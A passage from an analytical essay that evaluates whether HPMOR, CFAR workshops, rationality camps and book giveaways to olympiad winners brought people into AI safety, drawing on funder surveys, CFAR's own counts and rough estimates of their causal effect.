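He offered them free to winners of international and Russian olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology and chemistry. He sent out 400 sets in the first few weeks, and delivery cost about $5 a set. By January 2025, about 1,500 winners had received a set, including more than 60 medallists from the IMO and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Another 2,126 sets had gone to Russian libraries, and about 6,000 were left over. The crowdfunding money had run out, and Samin's team had spent about 2.2 million roubles of their own on postage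 and more books.

Unlike the medallists in Kyiv, these students had asked for the novel, and some had already read it. Samin also offered them *Human Compatible*, a book on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and later *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. About 250 of the first 400 students also asked for Russell's book, which suggests they were curious about AI. Because they asked for both books, nobody will be able to tell whether the novel or Russell's direct argument was responsible if any of them later takes up AI safety.

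In January 2025 Samin said that nobody was following up with the 1,500. He had their contact details but no time to use them, and other Russian-speaking effective altruists were busy. The only attempt so far had been an email about the Atlas Fellowship to those still at school, a couple of whom became fellows. He asked for a Russian speaker who understood AI risk to go through the list of medallists, send the most promising a short summary of the problem and offer each a call. He thought that for most researchers able to do this, it would be a slightly better use of time than their research.

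One reader said that the plan "screams 'cult tactic'". Samin answered that he wanted capable people to hear about what was probably the most important problem humanity had faced, and to be able to work on it if they decided they should. Another reader mistook his books for the result of the $28,000 grant, which was for a different project, and complained that he had given away fan fiction and then lost track of the recipients. Samin had just admitted that he had lost track of them.

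Samin later bought 1,500 copies of the Russian edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He then emailed 1,700 olympiad winners who had received the novel from him and offered them a free copy. Within days he had shipped 173 printed copies and sent 43 electronic ones, or about one for every eight emails. This was a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's 2009 plan. That is a good response rate for an offer like this, but Samin did not make the same offer to winners who had never received the novel, and they might have accepted just as often.

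Samin also asks recipients to fill in a feedback form some time after their books arrive. On 1 May 2026 Samin published *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR? Our data*. Students who request a free novel are more likely than other winners to enjoy it, so their opinions are a poor guide to what a typical winner would think. A reader can also love the book and still go into a field other than AI safety, such as topology. Samin does not treat the form as central, and has said that the long-term effect is hard to measure.

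Samin has also made the much larger claim that "approximately everyone" of Russian origin now working on AI safety got into it because of HPMOR, though he called the evidence anecdotal. His latest example was a gold medallist in informatics who had just contacted him and was taking a technical course in AI safety. Samin knows this group well, but he meets many of its members through the novel. He also says the novel is so popular in Russia that the country's largest broker used it in a New Year advertisement. If most mathematical teenagers in Russia have at least tried the book, most future AI safety researchers from there will have too, whether or not it changed their plans.

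Two IMO medallists who joined the discussion disagreed about the project. One had read the novel ten years earlier, cited it as part of the reason for going into AI safety, and thought it "extremely reasonable" to contact the winners. The other doubted that olympiad medallists were such a useful audience and saw no value in giving the fan fiction to potential researchers. Neither addressed how other Russians had entered the field.

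### How often would the book have to work?

Suppose a donor would pay $300,000 for one additional AI safety researcher. Yagudin budgeted $28,000 for 650 sets, or about $43 a set, so the gift would break even if roughly one recipient in 7,000 changed career because of it. The whole project would need a 9% chance of producing one researcher. It is understandable, then, that one of Habryka's supporters considered the proposal among the "safest bets" on the fund's list. Samin's backers had already paid for the printing, so his parcels needed to succeed only once in 60,000 times to justify the postage.

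This arithmetic shows only that a small effect would justify the book's cost, not that the book has that effect. It also doesn't answer the critic's question of whether this was the best use of the money, because other gifts would meet the same standard. A $10 paperback about AI, for example, would need to win over only one reader in 30,000.

If the gift also discourages just one medallist in 7,000 who would otherwise have become a researcher, that cancels out the benefit.

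Tracking the recipients would not show whether the book works often enough either. If it worked exactly as often as the donor needs, there would still be about a 91% chance that 650 recipients produced no additional researchers, so finding none would not indicate failure. Finding two or three researchers among the recipients would not prove success, since some medallists enter the field without the book.

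A proper test would need a randomly chosen comparison group. Samin could have sent sets to a random half of the students who asked for one and promised the rest theirs later. Several years later, someone who did not know which students were in which half would have to find out what all of them were doing, including those who never answered an email. Even then, the test would measure the effect of owning a printed set rather than reading the novel, because anyone in the comparison group could read it free online, and some who asked for a set had already read it.

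If 1% of olympiad winners would go into AI safety without the book, and the book doubled that to 2%, a study would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The two groups together would be three times as many people as Samin had reached by January 2025. To detect one additional researcher in 7,000, a study would need more than seven million people in each group. A realistic study would have to measure earlier, more common steps, such as finishing the first volume, asking for a book about AI or applying to a summer camp, and then guess how many of the people who take them go on to a career in AI safety.

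The contest in Kyiv also created a small accidental experiment. Contestants needed 16 points for a bronze medal, which came with the books, so a girl with 15 points did not get them, although she was probably about as good a mathematician as one with 16. The scores are public and most of the 2019 contestants are now in their twenties, so anyone could look up what the girls just above and below the cutoff went on to do. There are few of them, and a medal can itself affect a career, so the comparison would also need contestants from earlier years, when medals came without the novel.

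## How many researchers came through these channels? (surveys and counts, 2017–2026)

Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, the programme that trains AI safety researchers, read HPMOR and LessWrong in high school. His route into the field was less direct than this suggests, according to a summary of his career published in 2026 by Asya, a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, though a generous count would still include him among the novel's recruits. He did not expect human-level AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism, around 2020. By then he was a physics doctoral student at the University of Queensland, where he helped run the effective altruism group, and his interest had moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter. Ord's *The Precipice* turned him towards AI. He took an AI safety course, applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations, and joined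 the MATS pilot. He then sent one of its organisers a document on how he would improve the programme, and they invited him to help run it.

Kidd came across the idea early, through the novel and the website. It is less clear whether they were an important influence on him, and nobody can say whether he would be at MATS if he had never read them. A count of researchers who first came across AI risk through one of these channels will be much larger than a count of those who would be doing something else without it. Most published figures fall between the two, because they record what people say influenced them.

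### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, the channels' main funder, made the most careful attempt to find out how many researchers came through them. Between September and November 2020, they surveyed people who worked, or might soon work, on improving the long-term future. They invited 242 people and 217 answered. Each respondent received $200 for filling in a form that took about three hours.

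Open Philanthropy had asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people with promising careers. As a guide, it told them to recommend someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person from being barred from the field. Some advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about.

Respondents first named the four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. They could name anything, and their 867 answers included medical school and supportive families. A little over half of the answers had no clear connection to effective altruism or related ideas.

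Respondents later rated 34 influences, including organisations, writings and places for discussion. Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into "impact points". An influence got 1 point from a respondent it had slightly helped, 3 from one it had helped and 10 from one it had helped a lot. Each respondent could give the highest rating to at most three influences. Hindrances counted for −1, −3 or −10. If a respondent ticked two boxes for the same influence, Open Philanthropy took the average.

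Suppose a respondent says that Yudkowsky's writing helped her a lot, and that CFAR both helped her and slightly hindered her. Yudkowsky's writing gets 10 points, and CFAR gets 1, the average of 3 and −1. Open Philanthropy then multiplied each score by a weight, its guess at how much good the respondent's career would do. If her weight is 50, she adds 500 points to Yudkowsky's total and 50 to CFAR's. Someone with a weight of 10 who gave the same answers would add 100 and 10. Finally, Open Philanthropy divided each influence's total by the total for all influences.

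Most weights were below 100 and a few were much larger, so a handful of people could change the results. One adviser weighted all 217 respondents, many of whom the adviser did not know, by reading their career histories and plans. Other advisers then corrected the weights they disagreed with. Rose called the weights guesses and published the main findings with and without them.

He ranked the influences in three other ways, by counting how often people mentioned them or put them among the most important. Yudkowsky's writing was near the top on most of these measures. So were the works of Bostrom and Singer, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI formed a second group that did as well as the leaders on some measures and worse on others. No influence received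 more than 10% of the impact points.

Fewer than 16 of the survey's 217 respondents named CFAR among their top four factors, which was enough for fourth place on the unweighted count. CFAR's rank also depended on how Open Philanthropy divided credit for programmes that CFAR ran with MIRI, such as the workshops for computer scientists. When a respondent named one of these, Open Philanthropy gave each organisation half the credit. Salamon, who had worked for both, recommended this split.

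People's accounts of what influenced them also changed with how the survey asked. Rose examined 50 respondents' answers closely and found that about a fifth named one organisation, work or forum among the most important factors in their lives, then preferred a different one when they saw the list. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents saw its name, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of it themselves. The survey was not anonymous to the funder, so some respondents may have favoured it out of politeness.

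The sample leaves out everyone who read a few chapters or attended a workshop and lost interest. Even among the people who stayed, organisations and writings associated with rationality drew more negative reactions than others did. The sample is also limited by period, since Rose wanted people who had come to notice since mid-2017 and thought most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018. HPMOR was finished by March 2015, so the survey probably missed many of its early readers. It was better timed to capture CFAR's influence, because CFAR's programmes for AI researchers only began in 2015.

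Some respondents worked on biosecurity or on recruiting for effective altruism rather than on AI, and many had not decided what to work on. Yudkowsky's writing received the same points whether it helped someone start a career in AI research or in pandemic preparedness.

### Where they first heard of it

Rose also asked how people had first learned about effective altruism or similar ideas, including rationality and Bostrom's work on existential risk. He read the answers and sorted them by source. Because friends often played a part, he had to decide when to credit them. If a friend casually recommended HPMOR, and the respondent loved it and ended up spending a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. He reasoned that any friend could have made the recommendation, but only that book would have had the effect. He admitted that this rule might be ill-advised.

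Open Philanthropy found that LessWrong and HPMOR had each introduced a somewhat larger share of its respondents than of the effective altruists who answered a general survey that year. This could be because these channels were good at finding people who go on to demanding careers, or because Open Philanthropy's advisers knew a lot of people from LessWrong. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

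The median respondent first heard of the ideas at 20, and 27% had heard of them by 18. On average, respondents thought 16 would have been the best age for them to first hear of them. This supports the case for the summer camps, although people who are happy with where they ended up may wish they had started sooner.

HPMOR continued to introduce people to effective altruism after it was finished. In *EA Survey 2022*, Willem Sleegers and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities asked effective altruists of all kinds where they had first heard of the movement. Respondents who named a book mentioned only Singer's books and William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* more often than HPMOR. The share of people introduced through LessWrong had been shrinking for years.

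### The survey of 2023

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, and Asya published some of the results in 2026. The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of research, policy and recruiting organisations, and promising people early in their careers. They again named their four most important influences, without a list to choose from. The results for these channels and a few others are below.

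| Influence | Respondents naming it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Yudkowsky had far more mentions than any other author. MacAskill came next with 17, followed by Singer with 14 and Bostrom and Ord with 12 each. These mentions came eight years after the last chapter of HPMOR, from a sample that included many people too young to have followed the novel as it came out.

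The table's "Eliezer's writing" category covers everything he wrote. Some of the 37 people who mentioned it will have meant HPMOR and some the Sequences. Others may have meant his essays arguing that AI is likely to kill everyone, which would be evidence for recruiting people by raising AI risk directly. Asya could not share the individual answers, so the share who meant HPMOR is unknown. University groups had more than twice as many mentions, but that count combines a great many groups, while this one covers a single author.

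The rows also can't be added up to count people, because one person could name both LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing. The rows for Yudkowsky, LessWrong, ESPR and Atlas contain 62 mentions, which could have come from between 37 and 62 people, or 11% to 19% of the sample.

CFAR and SPARC do not appear in the table, though they may still have influenced some respondents. The lowest entries have five mentions, so if the table is complete down to that point, neither had more than four. It may not be complete, because Asya presented it as a list of commonly named influences and sorted the answers by hand into groups whose boundaries she called somewhat subjective. A low count for CFAR could be because its joint workshops with MIRI had ended in early 2020 and many respondents were just starting out. SPARC had run every year, but it took only about thirty students at a time, and most would still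 have been at university.

Seven mentions is a respectable result for ESPR, which has taught fewer than 400 students in total, though some of the seven may not have been students. Aric, another of the people whose careers Asya described, had already been persuaded at a workshop that AI risk mattered when he taught at the Atlas Fellowship. There he met Chana Messinger, who later brought him to 80,000 Hours to make videos. A camp can help the movement by introducing its instructors to one another, but this isn't the same as recruiting teenagers.

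Asya works for the funder of many of these programmes, and she said openly that she published the figures to persuade more people to take up this kind of work. She summarised eight careers with the help of the AI model Claude, and only Kidd's summary mentions HPMOR or LessWrong. The summaries mention university groups, workshops and MATS much more often.

### CFAR's own counts

CFAR had the best information on whether its workshops worked, and an obvious interest in finding that they did. For its impact report, CFAR (2017) surveyed its alumni and counted those who were on a path that would do a lot of good, provided that the path was substantially better than their old one and that CFAR had played a significant part in the change. Of 894 alumni, 159 qualified.

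Most of the 159 were not AI safety researchers. The largest group, 32 people, qualified mainly as donors, which required giving at least $5,000 or planning to give 5% of income. Another 27 were working on other causes within effective altruism or preparing to, and 17 led local groups or had helped with events. Fifteen had worked for MIRI or collaborated with it, and 19 had worked with other organisations, including DeepMind and charity evaluators. Another 28 had taken concrete steps towards technical work on AI safety but had no job in it and no record of relevant research. CFAR may have missed some people, because about half of the alumni did not fill in the survey and many who did wrote very little.

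CFAR then asked for interviews with 29 of the alumni whose work seemed most valuable. It dropped five because CFAR had not affected their path much, and two others did not reply or did not want a profile. Interviewers asked the remaining 22 what the "counterfactual you", who had never come across CFAR, would be doing. This was a sensible question because people like to be agreeable and tend to say yes when asked whether CFAR helped, but when asked about this other self, they tend to say they would be doing valuable work too.

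Twelve of the 22 worked on AI safety, nine of them in technical research. All twelve had known about AI risk before their first workshop, and for eight it was already a major focus. CFAR seems to have helped people who were already interested make up their minds. One person, for example, realised they could leave university early.

By CFAR's rough scoring, each participant in the AI-focused programmes also gained about 3.3 times as much expected impact as a participant in the ordinary workshops. That figure is the average of two estimates. CFAR got 3.7 by giving every programme a person attended full credit for that person's change, and 2.9 by crediting only the first programme. Neither estimate corrects for selection, since people who sign up for three weeks of AI safety research are more likely to become AI safety researchers anyway.

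CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019) listed 66 people doing technical alignment research at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended some kind of workshop, and CFAR believed that workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" in at least 15 of the careers.

The first number is more than half of the researchers at five of the leading organisations, but some may have attended after they were hired. Most of MIRI's staff had been to a workshop. The second number is more useful, though it may include people whose careers were only slightly affected. CFAR reported separately that 12 graduates of the workshops for computer scientists had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and that the workshops had contributed to nine of these. Three of the 12 had since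 left. MIRI had hired six graduates.

CFAR published these figures in a post that also asked for donations. It acknowledged that it did not think its staff or the participants could predict very well what would have happened without the workshops.

This is a common problem in the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, by Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 programmes that train or place people, including MATS. None had published a comparison with people who did not take part. All 17 had rejected many applicants, so each could have looked up what the applicants it had narrowly rejected were doing a year or two later. CFAR and the camps were not among the 17, but CFAR also interviewed its applicants, and its published counts include no such comparison.

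Thomas-Walters pointed out that a programme adds a researcher to the field only if that person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job instead. Hardly any programme has asked employers about the second condition, but CFAR's case studies (January 2017) include an answer from Soares, who then ran MIRI. He said that from 2013 to 2016 MIRI was so short of researchers that if one of them had not joined, its team would most likely have been smaller. If he was right, each extra hire in those years was a net addition.

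### Four careers

The same case studies include people's own guesses at how likely they would have been to end up in AI safety without CFAR. Such guesses are rare, but CFAR chose these cases to show its influence, so they are among its strongest examples.

Patrick LaVictoire was choosing between an academic career and a data science job when he attended a workshop in 2012. Techniques he learned there helped him decide to leave academia for Silicon Valley. He also got to know people around MIRI better, which led him to attend MIRI's own workshops, write a paper with its researchers and join it in 2015. He thought CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%. If so, CFAR deserves about half the credit for his being there, because 30 of every 60 people in his position who joined would have joined anyway.

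Jessica Taylor was already part of the rationality community near San Francisco and expected to do machine-learning research at Google. She spent much of her workshop in January 2015 thinking and talking about her career, and decided to work at MIRI instead, where she led one of its two lines of research. She thought she would probably have ended up there anyway, but put the chance that she would not have at between 10% and 50%.

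Scott Garrabrant was a graduate student in mathematics who had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems. At the 2015 summer fellows programme he met people who made him excited about working at MIRI, and he rushed through the rest of his doctorate in five months. He then did most of the work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares considered it MIRI's most important result in five years. Garrabrant thought that without the programme he would most likely have joined half a year later, but he might have taken a university post in combinatorics.

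Victoria Krakovna's story is the closest to what Yudkowsky had planned in 2009. She had read about rationality online but had not thought much about AI safety when she attended a forerunner of the CFAR workshops in the summer of 2011. That autumn she moved to Boston for her doctorate and looked up people she had met at the workshop. Talking with them led her to take AI risk more seriously. In 2013 she and others started a shared house called Citadel. Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, visited, and the following year she helped them found the Future of Life Institute. She met DeepMind's leaders at the institute's conference in January 2015 and later joined DeepMind's safety team. She thought she would have been less likely to work on AI safety without the Boston community, and less likely to be part of that community without the workshop, but she did not estimate how much less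 likely.

A simple count would include each of these people once but leave out the institute that Krakovna helped to found and the people who later followed them into the field. Benya Fallenstein was MIRI's first major research hire after it turned to technical work. She had hesitated to leave her doctoral programme until she talked it through with a CFAR staff member after a workshop in 2013. She then asked MIRI to bring in Soares, who thought he would otherwise have arrived at least a couple of years later.

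### A rough range

These figures can be combined to estimate how many of today's researchers came through the channels, but the result would not be a measurement. The estimate also needs a figure for the size of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts it at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in other work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. One reader thought this was a serious undercount that left out dozens of organisations, and the author agreed to add the ones the reader had listed.

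The estimate applies the 2023 survey results to the 600 technical workers, assuming they would name the same influences as the respondents did. It probably overstates the role of these channels, because the field has grown quickly since 2023 and newer recruits have had more ways to enter it.

Of the 37 people who named Yudkowsky's writing, between a quarter and three quarters (9 to 28 people) may have had the novel HPMOR in mind. This range is another assumption, and it is wide because there is no evidence for either limit.

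ESPR and Atlas had 13 mentions between them, and CFAR and SPARC may have had up to four each. The low estimate is 9 people, which assumes that everyone who named a camp or workshop also named the novel. The high estimate is 49 (28 + 13 + 8), which assumes that nobody did. That is 3% to 15% of the 329 respondents. If the same shares hold for 600 technical workers, 16 to 89 of them would count one of these channels among their four main influences.

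The last step is to guess what share of those people would not otherwise be in the field, using Taylor's range of 10% to 50%. LaVictoire's answer is at the top of that range. Ten per cent of 16 is about 2 people, and 50% of 89 is about 45. The second row of the table shows the same calculation with LessWrong and all of Yudkowsky's writing included.

| Channels counted | Respondents (of 329) | Technical workers influenced (of 600) | Would not otherwise be in the field |
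|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, workshops and camps | 9–49 | 16–89 | 2–45 |
| The same, with LessWrong and all of Yudkowsky's writing | 37–70 | 67–128 | 7–64 |

If the 500 people in policy and other non-technical work are like the rest, the range in the first row becomes 3 to 82. If the field is 50% larger than estimated, every figure for the workforce rises by 50%.

The last step is the least certain. Taylor and LaVictoire were talking about workshops they attended as adults, when they were already choosing between jobs. Someone who read HPMOR at fifteen has much less idea what they would have become without it, and the true share for the novel could be above or below Taylor's range. The estimate also leaves out researchers for whom the novel was a fifth or sixth influence, and doesn't subtract people who would have entered the field but were put off by the novel.

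CFAR's 2019 count is a partial check on the range. If workshops played a part in 15 careers, and 10% to 50% of those would not have happened otherwise, CFAR had added between 2 and 8 researchers at the five organisations by then. That is compatible with the range, although it relies on the same guess from Taylor.

### Larger claims for the novel

People who know the field often rate the novel's influence higher than this. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk, and HPMOR, shaped their choice of career. The former doubter who wrote that MIT students privately credit the fan fiction made a stronger claim, as did Samin about Russians in the field.

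If students hide the novel from their professors, public biographies will understate its effect. But respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey had little reason to hide it, because Open Philanthropy had been paying for rationality camps since 2016, and 89% of them left all of Yudkowsky's writing out of their top four influences. The survey may undercount people whose first step was the novel, since someone who read it at school and joined a university group five years later may list only the group. Even so, the novel is very unlikely to be the main reason that most respondents are in the field.

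The claim about prominent researchers may still be true. People become prominent partly because they have been in a field for a long time, and in 2012 someone who wanted to learn about AI risk had few sources other than Yudkowsky and the institutions near him. If the novel had brought in 30 researchers by 2022, they would have made up a tenth of the 300 people then doing technical work, but only a twentieth by 2025, because the field had doubled.

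## Did teaching rationality first work better than raising AI risk directly? (2015–2026)

Nobody has published a trial comparing teaching rationality first with raising AI risk directly, so the best available test of Yudkowsky's 2009 plan is to check each of its steps. For the plan to work, the training had to improve people's reasoning, better reasoners had to take AI risk seriously, and some of them had to work on it. CFAR's graduates reported that they were better organised and somewhat happier, but CFAR never showed that its graduates judged difficult questions more accurately. The graduates it counted as its best successes in AI safety had all known about the subject before they attended.

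### Participants a year later

In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, CFAR research associate Dan Keys (2015) compared participants' survey answers from about a week before a workshop with their answers roughly a year afterwards. Of the 196 people who filled in the first survey between February 2014 and April 2015, 135 filled in the second. Their average age was 27. The questions covered well-being, personality, habits and work, and many came from standard psychological scales.

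Keys reported the changes as effect sizes. An effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores varied before the workshop. An effect of 0.3 would lift an average participant above 62% of the original group.

| Measure | Effect size | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and finishing projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
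| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people find a useful new technique | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Solving a reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The two largest effects are also the easiest to doubt. CFAR wrote the questions behind them, and its workshops teach people to plan for obstacles and use their emotions, so graduates know which answers sound good. Keys made this point himself. Participants had less room to flatter themselves about income, which did not change, though a year may be too short for a career to improve. The share of participants with a partner rose from 58% to 67%.

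The questions about reasoning matter most for the argument about AI. Keys tested for four common errors, including overconfidence and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number sways an estimate. He gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody could improve through practice. This gave him so few answers to each question that he couldn't detect three of the errors in the group, either before or after the workshop.

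The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did. With about 60 people in each half, this gap could easily be due to chance. Keys would have needed about 450 in each half to detect it reliably. He wrote that participants' "epistemics", meaning how well they form beliefs, had not been a focus of the study.

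There was also no control group. Keys explained that CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them from attending for a year. He tried to estimate the possible bias in other ways. If everyone who skipped the second survey had not changed, the largest effect would shrink from 0.45 to 0.31. Ordinary maturing seemed too slow to explain the results, since conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year in people's twenties. He had less evidence on whether people sign up at a low point and would have recovered anyway. He polled five colleagues, who thought on average that participants arrived feeling slightly better than usual. A reader suggested an easier comparison group made up of people who had wanted to come but couldn't make the dates.

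CFAR ran a small randomised trial in 2012. It found gains in emotional stability and in participants' confidence that they could solve problems, but it measured so many outcomes in so few people that some gains were likely to appear by chance. By the end of 2015 CFAR had not published the full results, and a staff member wrote that this was a mistake.

A later critic asked in *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* why CFAR did not routinely track standard measures. Keys replied that it did, but mainly as a "sanity check" that the workshops were having some effect. The results arrived months later, were too noisy to compare workshops, and could not show which class had helped, so instructors needed other evidence to improve their classes.

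Reasoning may still be teachable. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports a field experiment in which such classes had that effect. This makes Yudkowsky's assumption more plausible, but it doesn't show that a four-day retreat is enough.

### Persuasion or self-selection

If rationality training led people to worry about AI, many of CFAR's successes should have arrived with no interest in it. When CFAR counted the alumni who were doing more good because of CFAR, 32% of those already involved with effective altruism or the rationality community qualified, compared with 14% of the rest. The workshops could therefore reach newcomers, but donors and organisers of local groups also qualified, so most of these people may not have been converts to AI safety. CFAR had also recognised most of the 22 alumni it profiled as especially promising when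 they first arrived.

Surveys of effective altruists show a similar problem on a larger scale. *EA Survey 2020*, by David Moss and Jacob Schmiess, asked respondents to rate causes on a five-point scale. The average rating for AI risk had risen steadily since 2015, while that for global poverty had fallen. People who were more involved in the movement also rated the long-term causes more highly. These results are consistent with people gradually adopting the community's view of AI as they spend time in it, but don't establish that this happens.

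Members may change their minds about AI, but the figures would look the same if the people who disagreed had left. If 20 out of 100 members care most about AI and 40 of the others drop out, the share rises from 20% to 33% without anyone changing their mind. Moss and Schmiess warned about this. In the previous year's survey, disagreement over causes had been the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in the movement. One reader knew many people who had drifted away partly because they saw the concern with the distant future as "motivated speculation".

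Some people did switch causes after joining. Of the 2019 survey respondents who had, 57% had switched from global poverty, and most seemed to have moved towards the long-term future. So the community persuaded some members and lost others, but nobody has worked out the proportions. The survey also can't isolate the effect of rationality training, because it covers effective altruists whether or not they had taken a class or read the Sequences.

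### From worry to work

Many people took AI risk seriously for years before they did anything about it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic, was already interested in AI safety when he attended the 2015 summer fellows programme, but he had assumed he needed several more years of education before he could contribute. According to CFAR, he realised there that he did not have to wait for permission, and he later became a MIRI research associate. Eric Rogstad, a software engineer, thought that without his 2014 workshop he would have stayed in an ordinary job and given away 10% of his income. Meeting people who worked on existential risk full-time made him consider doing so himself.

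Both men needed little persuading about AI, but they did need to meet people who were already doing the work and could show them it was possible. CFAR was good at arranging such meetings, particularly when it said openly that a programme was about AI. Only about one in nine of its programmes focused on AI, but CFAR found that for four of the nine technical researchers it profiled, one of these programmes had been the most influential part of its involvement with them.

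The careers that Asya collected in 2026 include the same kind of second push, mostly without CFAR. Max had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but did not know that anyone was trying to make it safe. At a retreat in 2022, someone offered him a job teaching on a machine-learning course run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He stayed in the San Francisco area for six weeks instead of the three days he had planned, and the job led to an internship. Marius received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015 and spent years studying machine learning to prepare. He founded Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, only after attending MATS in 2023.

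Asya suspects that events work by making a career change feel like a real possibility to people who have been reading about the subject with detachment. She adds that events don't need to be exceptionally good to do this. If she is right, much of what CFAR achieved for AI safety came from putting the right people in a house together for several days, and a workshop on almost any shared interest might have done as well.

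### Salamon's explanation

In *Comment reply*, CFAR co-founder Salamon (2022) tried to explain why CFAR had not got further towards an art of rationality that helped people make progress on hard problems such as AI risk. She described her answer as guesswork and spoke only for herself.

Her main explanation was that CFAR had judged its classes by the wrong signs. Instructors kept a class if they found it convincing and students liked it and seemed changed by it. They seldom checked whether it helped anyone with a difficult real-world task, because such checks are slow and often disappointing. An instructor who skipped them could produce more classes and get more praise. Yudkowsky had foreseen this danger and proposed that rationality teachers be required to be good at something else too.

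Salamon had hoped that AI safety would provide the missing test, because people who believed their lives depended on clear thinking would want techniques that worked. But it takes years to find out whether a technique has helped make AI safe. She found herself responding instead to whether it made people want to work on AI safety, which an instructor can see by the end of the week.

Her example was "internal double crux", in which a person holds a conversation between two conflicting parts of their mind. She based it partly on what mathematicians do when they have checked a proof but still don't see why the theorem is true. They go back and forth between the proof and their intuition until the two agree. At the workshops for computer scientists, many participants spent about 90 minutes using the exercise to consider whether AI risk was real. Salamon gave it a prominent place largely because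 it often persuaded people.

She later came to think that the exercise often helped people talk themselves into things. One man, whom she calls Bob, had burnt out working on AI safety. After a session with her, he stopped worrying about burnout, returned to the work, and burnt out again about a year later. His hesitation had been justified, and the exercise had helped the more articulate part of his mind overrule it.

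At the same workshops she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks and often kept quiet when her opinions differed from MIRI's. MIRI published little of its research then, so she wanted participants to judge it by how clever its people seemed. She thought she was showing them honest evidence, but later saw that she had started from the wish to be trusted and worked backwards.

This testimony is strong because it reflects badly on the person giving it. It also supports Yudkowsky's 2009 claim that a teacher who keeps turning the lesson towards his own cause will teach badly. Salamon had tried to follow his advice and told colleagues to help people think without trying to persuade them of anything, but the pressure to recruit still shaped the lessons.

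The reader whose question prompted Salamon's essay had suggested a simpler explanation, that the things that hold people back may be very hard to fix by training. Salamon did not discuss this hypothesis, having said that she would skip those that seemed wrong to her. Keys's results don't rule it out for reasoning. If it is correct, better ways of testing classes would have shown CFAR sooner that the classes weren't working, but would not have produced a powerful art of rationality.

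Other readers wanted to try again. One proposed splitting CFAR into a group that invented techniques and a group that taught them, which would test them on scientists, artists and entrepreneurs and report back. Another, who had come to LessWrong hoping to learn a "martial art of rationality", thought anyone trying to build one should study her essay first.

### The workshops since 2020

About 1,900 people have attended a CFAR programme of four and a half days or longer. Nearly all came before the pandemic, when the regular workshops stopped. CFAR tested a new version at a summer camp, then ran full workshops in November 2025 and early 2026. It announced another in *Upcoming CFAR workshop September 30th to October 4th SF Bay* (2026). About two thirds of the material is from the old curriculum.

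In *What's going on at CFAR?*, a fundraising appeal from the end of 2025, Salamon wrote that CFAR was no longer trying to recruit people to AI safety. She had been frightened about AI throughout the earlier workshops, and had paid most attention to participants who might do good research on it, give money or spread the community's ideas. She now wanted staff to be as ready to learn from participants as to teach them. In November the instructors seemed to enjoy the participants' company more, and the most popular activity was an afternoon in which people took turns helping one another with their own projects. Similar sessions in earlier years had left many people feeling hurried or even attacked.

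CFAR may not be able to afford its new approach. Between 2012 and 2020, most of its donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. It is not clear that enough people want to pay for a general education in rationality for its own sake. Salamon wrote that if the new approach could not pay for itself, she would close CFAR rather than go back to the old one.

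### Programmes that name AI risk from the start

Several programmes now openly recruit people into AI safety, as CFAR's summer fellowship did on a small scale. MATS gives aspiring AI safety researchers a mentor and a research project. BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety, and student groups at universities hold reading groups and retreats. Harvard's group grew out of weekly dining-hall meetings where seven to ten people talked about existential risk. A student called Gabe joined them after someone gave him *The Precipice* in his freshman year. He later ran the group and now works at OpenAI.

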